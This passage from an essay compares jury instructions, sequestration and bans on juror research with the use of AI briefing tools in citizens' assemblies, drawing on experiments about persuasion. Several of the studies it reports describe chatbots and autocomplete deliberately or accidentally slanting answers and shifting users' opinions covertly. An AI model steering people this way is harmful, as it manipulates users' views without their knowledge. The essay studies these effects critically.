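Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, tested several kinds of instruction on the same case. Their 1,432 American participants listened to about five minutes of deliberately ambiguous evidence against an employee accused of stealing, mostly $5,200 from his employer's safe. Some also heard that he had a criminal record or was a suspect in earlier thefts. To the researchers' surprise, none of the five versions of this information made participants significantly more likely to convict, but a wiretap of him admitting the theft made them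 far more likely to. The percentages below are shares of participants voting guilty, converted from the paper's odds ratios for the theft case.

| What participants heard | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, with no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, with a plain instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, with an explanation that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
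| Wiretap, with a request to make an effort because ignoring it is difficult | 75% |
| Wiretap, with a $0.50 bonus for matching the majority of those who never heard it | 75% |

All four interventions reduced the wiretap's effect, but the plain instruction removed only about a third of it, and even the two best interventions removed only about half. No court could pay jurors a bonus, but the bonus gave participants a reason to imagine judging the case without the wiretap. They still fell well short of disregarding it, which suggests that unwillingness was not the whole problem, although 50 cents is a weak incentive.

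The explanation about constitutional rights did no better than the plain instruction, which fits Steblay's finding about illegally obtained evidence. But Chicago Booth's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know* reports a mock trial by Dietvorst and Simonsohn in which jurors were more likely to ignore such evidence when given a more detailed explanation. The difference may be due to the quality of the explanation or the strength of the evidence, since an outright admission is among the hardest evidence to set aside.

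Sandberg and colleagues tried to build a better instruction with the multiphase optimization strategy, a method from public health research that tests the parts of an intervention before testing the whole. They chose four parts:

- The defense lawyer asks why the prosecution would bring up an old, inadmissible conviction, and suggests that its case is weak.
- The judge explains that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
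- Jurors commit at the start to disregarding any inadmissible evidence.
- Jurors write advice to help future jurors do the same.

In the first experiment, 322 people read about a fatal bar shooting in which the defendant claimed self-defense. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of the four parts, and only all four together had a significant effect. The chance of a not-guilty vote was 48% with none of the parts and 60% with all of them. But a design like this tests 15 effects, and even if none were real, at least one would look significant about half the time.

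The second experiment tested the full package by comparing four groups, 624 people in all. One group never heard about the old conviction, one heard about it without any objection, one heard about it and received the usual instruction, and one received the instruction plus the package. Conviction rates did not differ significantly among the groups overall. The odds of conviction were 1.47 times as high with the usual instruction alone as with the package, but that difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which ignores differences in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Calculated from the reported figures, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.93 to 2.30, so it includes 1, which would mean no difference.

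The package also had little bias to remove, because the old conviction had not significantly raised conviction rates without it. The group given the package convicted least often, even less than the group that never heard about the old conviction. The package may therefore have made jurors more lenient without making them better at disregarding the old conviction. Participants in both this experiment and Engel's decided alone, so neither shows whether fellow jurors would have held them to the instruction.

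### Judges, and the case for instructions

Many courts assume that judges can ignore information even if jurors cannot. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested this in 2005 by giving judges hypothetical cases. The judges had difficulty disregarding privileged conversations with a lawyer and demands disclosed in settlement talks. They did better with a statement that the court had suppressed because of how the authorities got it. According to the blog post *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 20.7% of the judges who knew about the statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges routinely suppress statements, so they may have more practice at ignoring them than at ignoring settlement demands. Legal training does not seem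 to give judges a general ability to disregard information.

Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) argues that evidentiary instructions probably do work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than others. He thinks lawyers have become too pessimistic about them, partly because it seems obvious that nobody can forget on command, and partly because they read the story model as proof that jurors cannot separate one item of evidence from the rest. He considers this pessimism harmful because if everybody assumes that instructions are a useful fiction, nobody has much reason to find out when they fail or to rewrite the ones that make no sense.

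The experiments mostly support him. Instructions removed a third to a half of the effect of a recorded admission, and in some studies jurors ignored an excluded item completely. A juror can remember a wiretap and still follow the instruction by declining to rely on it. But his position doesn't help a defendant facing evidence as strong as Engel's wiretap, and it depends on conditions that courts don't always provide, especially a reason that jurors find convincing.

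### A biased writing assistant

The closest AI counterpart to these experiments comes from studies of autocomplete, which suggests the next words as someone types. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote a simulated social media post with help from a slanted model. Their posts and their later survey answers moved toward the model's opinion, even among people who took plenty of time to write. Some of the same researchers then tested whether a warning would help. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total.

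In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had been instructed to favor testing, and could press tab to accept them. A third group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones.

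On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The autocomplete had more effect than the list of arguments. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who never accepted a suggestion.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from the newer GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. The opinions of people who used the tool again moved toward its position, while the control group's did not change. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the tool completed the sentence with an argument that the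 death penalty is unconstitutional. About three-quarters of the participants with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

The researchers warned some participants in the second experiment about the tool's bias before they wrote, and debriefed others afterwards. Neither reduced the shift in their opinions. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American, for *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, that the team had told people explicitly about the bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, was surprised because similar warnings and debriefings have protected people against misinformation.

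The experiments weren't designed to explain the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might adjust their opinions to match what they wrote, work out what they think from what they wrote, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. If either of the first two explanations is right, a debriefing comes too late, because the slant is already in an essay that the writer regards as their own. The researchers measured opinions only in the short term and deliberately biased the tool, so an ordinary tool with an accidental slant might have less effect.

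### When labels and warnings reduced AI influence

Merely labeling a text as AI-generated seems to do very little to reduce its influence. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and some saw no label. The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the labels made no significant difference.

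Warnings have had more effect when they specified the direction of the bias. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind. Before the conversation, some read that the system's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

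Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%. A milder version reduced it by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than a vaguer notice that AI systems have biases that companies try to correct. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they seem to have treated it as an opponent.

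ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus, under instructions to stay truthful, so the warning mostly led people to resist correction. All the warnings also described a bias against the participant's own party, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a tool that leaned their way, which they would have less reason to argue with.

Naming the affected items can help too. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose books and researchers then told them which products had sponsors. Sales fell by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points across five conditions, and all but the smallest drop were statistically significant. Participants knew which recommendation to reconsider and could still change their choice, which the people debriefed about autocomplete could not easily do.

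Even a precise warning does not remove all influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested people's judgments of guilt, which connects their work to the jury research. Participants watched a video in which a fictional official admitted to taking a bribe. Some versions were deepfakes, in which AI software had put another actor's face on the speaker. A control group saw a version with noise covering the admission. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake, and others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

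In the second of Clark and Lewandowsky's three experiments, 87% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video. The figure was 63% after a general reminder, 47% after a specific warning, and 10% in the control group. Average guilt ratings after the two warnings were nearly identical, so it is uncertain whether the specific one works better. Of the 47 people who read either warning and believed the video was fake, 45% still relied on it. The general reminder also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched a real video, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such reminders because they can make people distrust everything.

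The whole scenario was fiction, however, so some participants may have treated the fake confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A follow-up study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fake accusation by a witness. The specific warning again only partly reduced the accusation's influence, and undermining the witness's credibility did not make the warning more effective.

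### What a disclaimer on an AI summary can do

The AI that assembly members are likely to meet won't argue with them or fake a confession, so the more relevant concern is a mild, unannounced slant. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) gives a sense of how much such a slant might matter. The researchers gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A single conversation in which a chatbot openly set out to persuade people moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

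The effect was tiny partly because 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. In a deliberative assembly on housing, by contrast, everybody reads the AI summaries about housing. In another test, closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favorable view to some and a balanced one to others. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. That is modest, but group decisions can magnify a small shift.

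Forum members who read a disclaimer about AI bias have a harder task than jurors told to disregard evidence. A juror knows which item to ignore and that it should count for nothing. Even so, most of the wiretap's effect in Engel's study survived the plain instruction to disregard it. A user warned that a tool may be biased doesn't know which sentences the bias affected, in which direction, or how much to correct for it.

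Suppose an assembly on traffic reads an AI summary of its own discussion, under a notice that the text may contain errors or bias. Each sentence is accurate, but the summary gives four to the arguments for a new bus lane and one to the arguments against. A member can't tell from the text whether the imbalance came from the discussion or from the tool. She could discount the whole summary and lose accurate information, but if she discounts only the arguments for the bus lane, she may be correcting a bias that isn't there. Members who dislike the bus lane will probably find the notice more persuasive than members who like it, so the notice could itself bias the discussion.

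Reading a summary may influence people less than writing with a biased tool. In the first autocomplete experiment, arguments had less influence as a list than as suggestions during writing. But the 2025 labeling experiment tested ordinary reading, and the label didn't help there either.

A more useful notice would name the problem and give a reason, as a good judicial instruction does. For example, it could read "this summary leaves out the objections that six members raised about disabled parking." But to write that sentence, someone has to compare the summary with the transcript, and then they know enough to fix the summary. Judges have to rely on instructions because jurors have already heard the testimony, but the organizers of an assembly can correct a text before anyone reads it, so they have less excuse for relying on a warning.

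General disclaimers are still useful because members can't object to an AI tool, or ask to see the transcript, if they don't know that somebody used one. But organizers should not count on a disclaimer to protect members from steering. What members do before they read the AI's text may matter more than the wording of the disclaimer. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. Members of an assembly could likewise write down what they took from a discussion before they see the AI's version, which would also give them something to check it against.

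## Isolating jurors, and the ban on looking things up

Telling jurors to disregard something they have heard works only partly, so courts also try to keep outside information from reaching them. A judge can isolate the jurors, or send them home each night with orders not to read about the case, discuss it or research it. Most trials that last more than a day rely on such orders, which chatbots have made harder to enforce.

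### Sequestration

In a sequestered trial, the court houses the jurors apart from the public, usually in a hotel. Officers keep newspapers, television and the internet away from them and restrict their contact with other people, sometimes including each other. Judges order this mainly when news coverage is so heavy that jurors could hardly avoid it, or when they fear someone will bribe or threaten a juror.

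Judges can also isolate a jury for only part of a trial. At the 2021 trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who killed George Floyd, jurors went home each night during testimony. They parked at a secure location, and officers escorted them into the courthouse through a private entrance. The judge fully sequestered them only when deliberations began. This protected the discussion, but jurors still had their phones at home during the weeks when they were forming their opinions.

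Sequestration is rare and becoming rarer, because it is expensive and hard on jurors. The jury in O.J. Simpson's 1995 murder trial was sequestered for 265 days. That is 3,180 hotel nights for twelve jurors, not counting alternates, meals and guards. Jurors also lose most of their contact with family and friends. In April 1995, some of the Simpson jurors refused to come to court after the judge replaced some of the deputies who guarded them.

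Isolation may also put pressure on jurors to finish, since reaching a verdict is the quickest way to get home, and a juror in the minority might give in sooner. The Simpson jury deliberated for less than four hours before acquitting him. The jurors could have been tired, but they could equally have found the case easy, and we can't tell which from a single trial.

There is very little evidence that sequestration improves verdicts. The publicity experiments show that outside information can change verdicts, which is a reason to want isolation, but they don't test isolation. Judges reserve sequestration for a few notorious cases, so a comparison with ordinary trials couldn't separate its effects from those of the publicity and the lawyers. It also does nothing about what jurors read before the court selected them. The argument for it is mostly the common-sense one that jurors can't read material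 they have no access to.

### Going home under orders

Jurors who go home get repeated warnings instead. The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020), written for federal courts, begin the warnings during jury selection. The American Bar Association's *Standard 8-5.5. Cautionary Jury Instructions* recommends repeating them at the end of every trial day, explaining the reasons for them, and covering the sources that jurors use in daily life. Courts check compliance mostly by asking jurors. Under the Ninth Circuit's *2.1 Cautionary Instructions*, the judge can either ask the whole jury for a show of hands and offer to speak privately, or question each juror individually.

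How often jurors break the rule is uncertain. The best estimate available in 2012 came from a 2008 British survey of 668 former jurors from 62 trials, described in *Juror and Jury Use of New Media* by Hannaford-Agor, Rottman and Waters. In ordinary trials, 5% said they had looked for internet coverage of their case, compared with 12% in high-profile trials. If each of 12 jurors independently had a 5% chance of looking, 46% of juries would include at least one who did. With a 12% chance, 78% would. Jurors who search may cluster on certain juries, which would lower these figures, but some jurors probably didn't admit to searching, which would raise them.

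Courts find out about very few of these searches. A Reuters review found that lawyers challenged at least 90 American verdicts over jurors' internet use between 1999 and 2010, and judges ordered new trials or overturned verdicts in 28 of those cases. The United States held about 450,000 jury trials in the last three of those years alone. In one Florida drug trial, the judge learned that a juror had researched the case online. The judge then questioned the other 11, and eight admitted doing the same.

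Hannaford-Agor and colleagues ran a pilot study for the National Center for State Courts, a research body that supports American state courts. In 15 trials, six criminal and nine civil, they surveyed the judges and lawyers and gave jurors anonymous questionnaires before the court released them. No juror admitted to researching the case or communicating about it online. About 10% admitted discussing it too early with other jurors, and 6% admitted talking about it with family or friends.

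However, 28% of the jurors who served would have liked to research the case online. Among 506 people the courts called but did not select, 44% would have liked to look up legal terms and 26% to research the case. Only two-thirds of this group knew that researching the case would violate the judge's instructions, and 14% said they could not stay off the internet for a whole trial even if a judge told them to.

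The fact that no jurors admitted to online research is weak evidence that none did any. The judges had volunteered for the study, worried about the problem more than most, and warned their jurors often. Jurors also had reason to hide violations, since courts can fine or jail them. Their accounts of what they wanted are probably more reliable. They most often wanted legal terms explained, which a chatbot can do in seconds.

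Courts can reduce that temptation by giving jurors a proper way to ask questions. Under one option in the Third Circuit's *General Instructions for Civil Cases* (2026), jurors may submit written questions for witnesses. The judge reviews each question with the lawyers out of the jury's hearing, and everybody in the courtroom hears the answer. Taking away phones helps less because, as Hannaford-Agor and colleagues point out, a court can ban devices from its building but can't enforce a ban in jurors' homes without sequestering them.

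### The English offense of juror research

England has gone further and made research by jurors a specific crime. The Law Commission's *Contempt of court* project recommended the offense in December 2013, and Parliament enacted it in the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015*. Jurors commit it if, during the trial period, they intentionally seek information that they know, or ought reasonably to know, is or may be relevant to the case. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and a conviction disqualifies the person from jury service for ten years, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Passing the results to another juror is a separate offense.

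*The Criminal Procedure Rules* require court officers to give every juror written notice of these prohibitions. English judges can also make jurors hand over their electronic devices, as the barristers' firm Mountford Chambers notes.

The ban on juror research in the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* isn't limited to any particular technology. The official notes describe the Act's list of ways to seek information as non-exhaustive, so asking a chatbot about the case should count. A juror who reads an AI summary of the trial that a news app displayed unprompted probably would not commit the offense, because it requires intent, but would still have seen the summary.

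Hannaford-Agor and colleagues also note that threats of punishment give jurors a reason to conceal what they did. Making juror research a crime may therefore reduce it while making the remaining cases harder to detect. There is little data to show which effect is larger, in England or elsewhere. According to an article in the Australian bar journal Hearsay, Australia has hardly any statistics on how often jurors break the rules.

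### Two trials that stopped on the same day

On June 16, 2026, outside research stopped two American trials. One was in Dallas, Georgia, where a court was choosing a jury for a woman accused of murdering her husband. She says he took his own life. According to Court TV's *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case* (2026), the court clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answers with others waiting to be questioned. The judge held that person in contempt, released the rest of the group and rescheduled the trial for November. The husband died in 2019, and the pandemic had already delayed the case once.

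In the Los Angeles trial over the dog attack at Chris Brown's home, a juror caused a mistrial by sharing his online research. This mistrial was easier to repair. Curcio reports that a separate pool of prospective jurors was already waiting, so selection began again the same day and the judge planned to restart the trial that Thursday. She doesn't mention AI.

Both jurors told other people, so there were witnesses. If a juror reads a chatbot's answer at home and doesn't mention it, the court has no obvious reason to investigate. The other jurors may then take the chatbot's reasoning for that juror's own opinion, as happened with pretrial publicity on mock juries.

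### Why chatbot use is harder to trace

A court that suspects a juror did outside research has to establish what the juror saw and whether it could have affected the verdict. After a web search, the browser history usually lists the pages, and lawyers for both sides can compare them with the evidence. After a chatbot conversation, the court has to find out which chatbot the juror used, what the juror typed and how it replied, according to the National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026).

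Typing the question again won't establish what the chatbot told the juror. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, earlier parts of a conversation affect later answers, and the company may have updated the model since. Timoneda found that some chatbots also adjust their answers to the user's politics. If the juror's conversation survives, it is a better record than a browser history because it contains the exact question and answer, but the juror can usually delete it.

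Phone records may not help either, because a list of calls and texts would not show a conversation with a chatbot. After a Massachusetts murder trial ended with a deadlocked jury in September 2026, the defense asked the court to investigate one juror's alleged phone use. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports that the request covered any calls or texts the juror made between 8 a.m. and 4:30 p.m. on each day of deliberations. Nobody has accused the juror of wrongdoing, and the motion doesn't establish that the juror used a phone.

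A wrong answer from a chatbot is also harder for the juror to recognize. The National Law Review gives the example of a juror who asks for the standard of negligence in an injury case. The reply may sound like a lawyer's and include citations, yet describe another state's law or cite cases that don't exist. According to the commentary, published in June 2026, there were no known reports of a civil verdict being overturned because a juror had used AI. It suggested that such use had probably gone undetected.

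Jurors may not think of asking a chatbot as research, because they can do it without looking anything up. Suppose a juror tells a chatbot that a witness changed her story twice and asks whether to believe her. The reply is an argument about the verdict that the other jurors never hear and can't answer, even if it contains no fact from outside the trial.

### Jury instructions that name AI

Some courts now mention AI explicitly in their jury instructions. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Jury Instructions* (2025) invited comments in March 2025 on adding a mention of AI to the state's civil instruction, and nobody sent any. The court's final version, *13-110. Conduct of jurors* (2025), applies to cases pending or filed on or after December 31, 2025. After banning internet research, the judge tells jurors, "This prohibition includes the use of artificial intelligence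 (AI), such as ChatGPT." The ban lasts 24 hours a day until the jury returns its verdict.

Other courts rely on general wording. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026), the state's main civil instruction, doesn't name AI and was last revised in 2013. It forbids research of any kind and requires all jurors to see or hear the same evidence at the same time, a requirement that a private chat with an AI violates. The Third Circuit's 2026 instruction still gives Blackberries as an example of a smartphone, although it leaves judges to insert current examples. Its ban is broader than New Mexico's in one useful way, because it covers electronic tools that jurors might use "to help you decide the case." That wording would cover a juror who only wants a second opinion on a witness.

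The pilot study suggests that some jurors wouldn't realize the ban applies to AI, and naming AI should help them. It's unlikely to stop a juror who knows the rule and wants the answer anyway. The experiments on inadmissible evidence suggest that a convincing reason matters too, and New Mexico's instruction includes no reason specific to AI. A judge could explain that a chatbot may describe the wrong state's law, and that neither side would have a chance to correct it.

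### Why judges may use tools that jurors may not

Many judges can use the same kinds of tools at work. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues sent a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in their study population, and 112 replied. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%).

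With 112 replies, chance alone gives the 61.6% figure a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from the 78% of judges who did not reply, because judges who use AI may have been more or less willing to answer than those who don't. Only six appeals court judges responded, too few to tell us much about appeals court judges in general.

Court systems have begun to regulate this use. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) describes an interim policy that took effect in October 2025. Judges and staff may use only generative AI programs approved by the court system's technology division, initially including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. They must take training and check all output for errors and bias. AI may assist them but never replace their judgment, and approval doesn't mean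 a program suits every task.

New York joined at least four other states with similar rules, according to PYMNTS's *New York Courts Set AI Use Rules for Judges and Staff* (2025). The Judicial Council of California (2025) lets individual courts prohibit generative AI entirely. Judges in England and Wales have their own guidance, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025). Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, said that judges remain personally responsible for everything produced in their name, as quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

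The rules differ partly because judges have to find the law, and have long used books, databases and clerks to do it, while jurors receive the law from the judge and have no need to research it. The rules on facts are more alike, because American codes of judicial ethics generally forbid judges to investigate the facts of a case on their own. A judge who asked ChatGPT what a defendant had done would be in similar trouble to the juror in Georgia.

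That explanation doesn't cover a judge who uses AI to review documents, some of which may be evidence. The better justification for that use is that other people can check a judge's work. Judges commonly explain important rulings in writing, and the losing side can appeal. Jurors usually give no reasons, and courts can ask them very little afterwards. The National Law Review mentions two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, whose decisions contained serious errors linked to apparent AI use in their chambers. Lawyers could compare those written decisions with the record, but they couldn't do the same with a jury's discussion.

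This justification works better for invented facts than for slant. If an AI summary of a long exhibit plays down one side's best evidence, the judge's written reasons could be accurate in every sentence and still reflect that slant. Legal training may not help much, since judges in experiments by Wistrich and colleagues did poorly at ignoring some kinds of inadmissible information. Training in AI is also patchy. In the federal survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had not provided any, and 24.1% had no official AI policy for their chambers.

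Members of a citizens' assembly are free to do research, as judges are, but like jurors they don't have to explain their votes, so nobody can trace a private chatbot's influence on them by reading their reasons. It is safer for an assembly to provide a tool whose output everybody can see, and to limit what the tool can do.

### A device with one purpose

Courts already allow some technology into the jury room, with limits on its use. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5021. Electronic Evidence* (2025), a civil jury instruction dating from 2014, covers exhibits that exist only in electronic form. The court supplies the equipment, and jurors may use it only to view the exhibits, not to go online or read email.

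The instruction also covers the situation in *Briscoe*, where a court technician spent time with the jury. Jurors must request help by sending a note to the judge, and they must stop deliberating until the technician has left. While the technician is in the room, they may only describe the technical problem or ask how to operate the equipment.

A restricted AI tool could follow the same pattern. An assembly might provide one shared screen, with no internet connection, where members could search the briefing papers and the transcripts of testimony. The software would return exact passages with their page numbers and would not summarize them or answer questions about what to conclude. Organizers could build most of these limits into the software, whereas the California court depends on jurors to obey.

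Even this tool would have some influence, because a search returns only some passages and lists them in a particular order. If members read only the first three results, the ranking determines which evidence they see. Organizers could reduce the problem by listing results in the order they appear in the record and showing how many passages matched, so that members know how much they haven't read.

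## AI briefing tools that inform members before they deliberate

The AI briefing tools that researchers have tried in assemblies find passages and also write explanations, which organizers and experts normally do. A tool that only finds passages leaves members to do the reading.

### How assemblies brief members now

Organizers usually give members a briefing pack that lays out the facts and the main positions. Experts and advocates then speak to the members and answer their questions. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings and, in some cases, a board of people with different viewpoints to oversee the process. Such a board can do part of what opposing lawyers do at a trial. If the question is whether to close a street to cars, a shopkeeper and a cycling campaigner can both read the draft pack and object to a sentence before any member sees it.

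Human briefings have weaknesses too. Emilia Blank, who researches citizens' assemblies in Germany, says in the University of Wuppertal's *Working for more political participation* (2025) that some members don't dare to ask questions in front of an audience. She also says the way experts present their knowledge can affect members' attitudes as well as their understanding.

AI can write or simplify the briefing pack, answer members' questions, or interview members about their views before they meet. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries, lists the first two among nine types of use. In one case, Swindon Borough Council in England built a tool that simplifies technical documents for people with learning disabilities. In the University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make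 well-informed decisions*, a researcher describes interviewing ChatGPT to test it as a source of briefing material.

A board can check an AI-written briefing pack as it would a human-written one, but a chatbot is harder to supervise because the board can't check answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

### How slant gets into an answer

Briefing chatbots often use retrieval-augmented generation. Organizers load a collection of documents. When a member asks a question, software searches the collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

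Suppose a member asks the briefing tool, "Will closing Mill Street to cars hurt the shops?" The answer depends first on which sources the organizers loaded. If they included a survey of worried shopkeepers but no count of shoppers from a town that has already closed a street, the model can draw only on the worries. Even if the organizers included both, the search picks out only a few passages, and the word "hurt" may match the shopkeepers' complaints better than a table of numbers. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which AI summaries of search results relied too heavily on certain sources.

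The model then has to put something first, and early information can color how people read the rest, as it does for jurors. It also has to decide how much to say for each side, and it may do this unevenly. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot often ignored the drawbacks of universal basic income when arguing for it, but often began by acknowledging the benefits when arguing against it. It also raised the subject less often when arguing against, in an average of 1.8 conversations per user compared with 3.0 when arguing in favor. The researchers had not asked for either difference.

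Finally, the model may tailor its answer to the person asking, as Timoneda found when users with different politics asked about abortion. It might stress lost sales to a member who has mentioned that she owns a shop on Mill Street, and safety to a cyclist who asks the same question.

If members question a chatbot privately, they no longer all see the same information. Suppose 100 members each ask five questions, and 2% of the answers contain a serious mistake. That makes about ten mistakes, each seen by one person. If each reader has a 3% chance of noticing a mistake, about 97% of these mistakes will go unnoticed. A mistake in a shared briefing pack could mislead everyone, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 100 independent readers will notice it and can tell the others.

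### What short AI summaries do to opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* found that a single-paragraph AI summary can shift people's views. The experiment used mock search pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary, and the others had one that stressed either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. The figures below are shifts in standard deviations compared with people who saw no summary. A plus sign means a more favorable answer.

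| What people reported | After a summary stressing benefits | After a summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | -0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | -0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 (not significant) | -0.23 |

The attitudes of people who read opposite summaries differed by about half a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the favorable summary was more favorable than about 70% of those who read the unfavorable one. Support for policies, which is closer to what an assembly votes on, changed clearly only after people read summaries about harms. However, the difference in effect between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that summaries about harms are more persuasive than favorable ones.

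Summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but placement had no detectable effect on policy support. The summaries about benefits also had more effect on people who knew little about the issue. This is a concern for assemblies, which often ask randomly chosen people to consider a subject they have never studied.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly in a shopping experiment. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers also created opposite versions of real Amazon summaries by reversing their claims, so that a camera's fast autofocus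 became slow.

The source people read first anchored their judgment. Reviews could still change an opinion that a summary had formed, but a summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. If an assembly asks members afterwards whether the AI affected them, they may therefore sincerely underestimate its influence.

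People probably care more about a policy in their own town than about a friend's garbage bags, and they may defend a political opinion harder. Still, the result supports giving members the original documents before the AI summary. Many organizers would be tempted to give the summary first because it is an easy place to start.

### How much a conversation can persuade

A chatbot can influence people more than a fixed text, at least when it is instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about political issues. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

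The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A second project, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and let them choose the issues. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a follow-up, the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 55 words at human speed, instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. This cut the factual claims in each conversation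 from about 37 to about 12, and the AI then did no better than debaters the researchers had coached.

Persuasion increased with the number of claims, whether or not they were true. People were also poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

Among the 2,782 participants whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). This is little reassurance for an assembly, because its members may vote within days or weeks of their briefing, and their recommendations remain even if they later change their minds.

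A briefing tool isn't instructed to persuade, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The social media test by Velez and colleagues is a better guide to accidental slant, and its effect was modest. But a briefing tool is supposed to fill its answers with facts, and if most of the facts it chooses favor one side, it may persuade people without anyone intending it to.

Organizers might look for steering by surveying members' attitudes before and after the briefing, but members' votes might shift more or less than their survey answers suggest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

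### Trials with groups that deliberated

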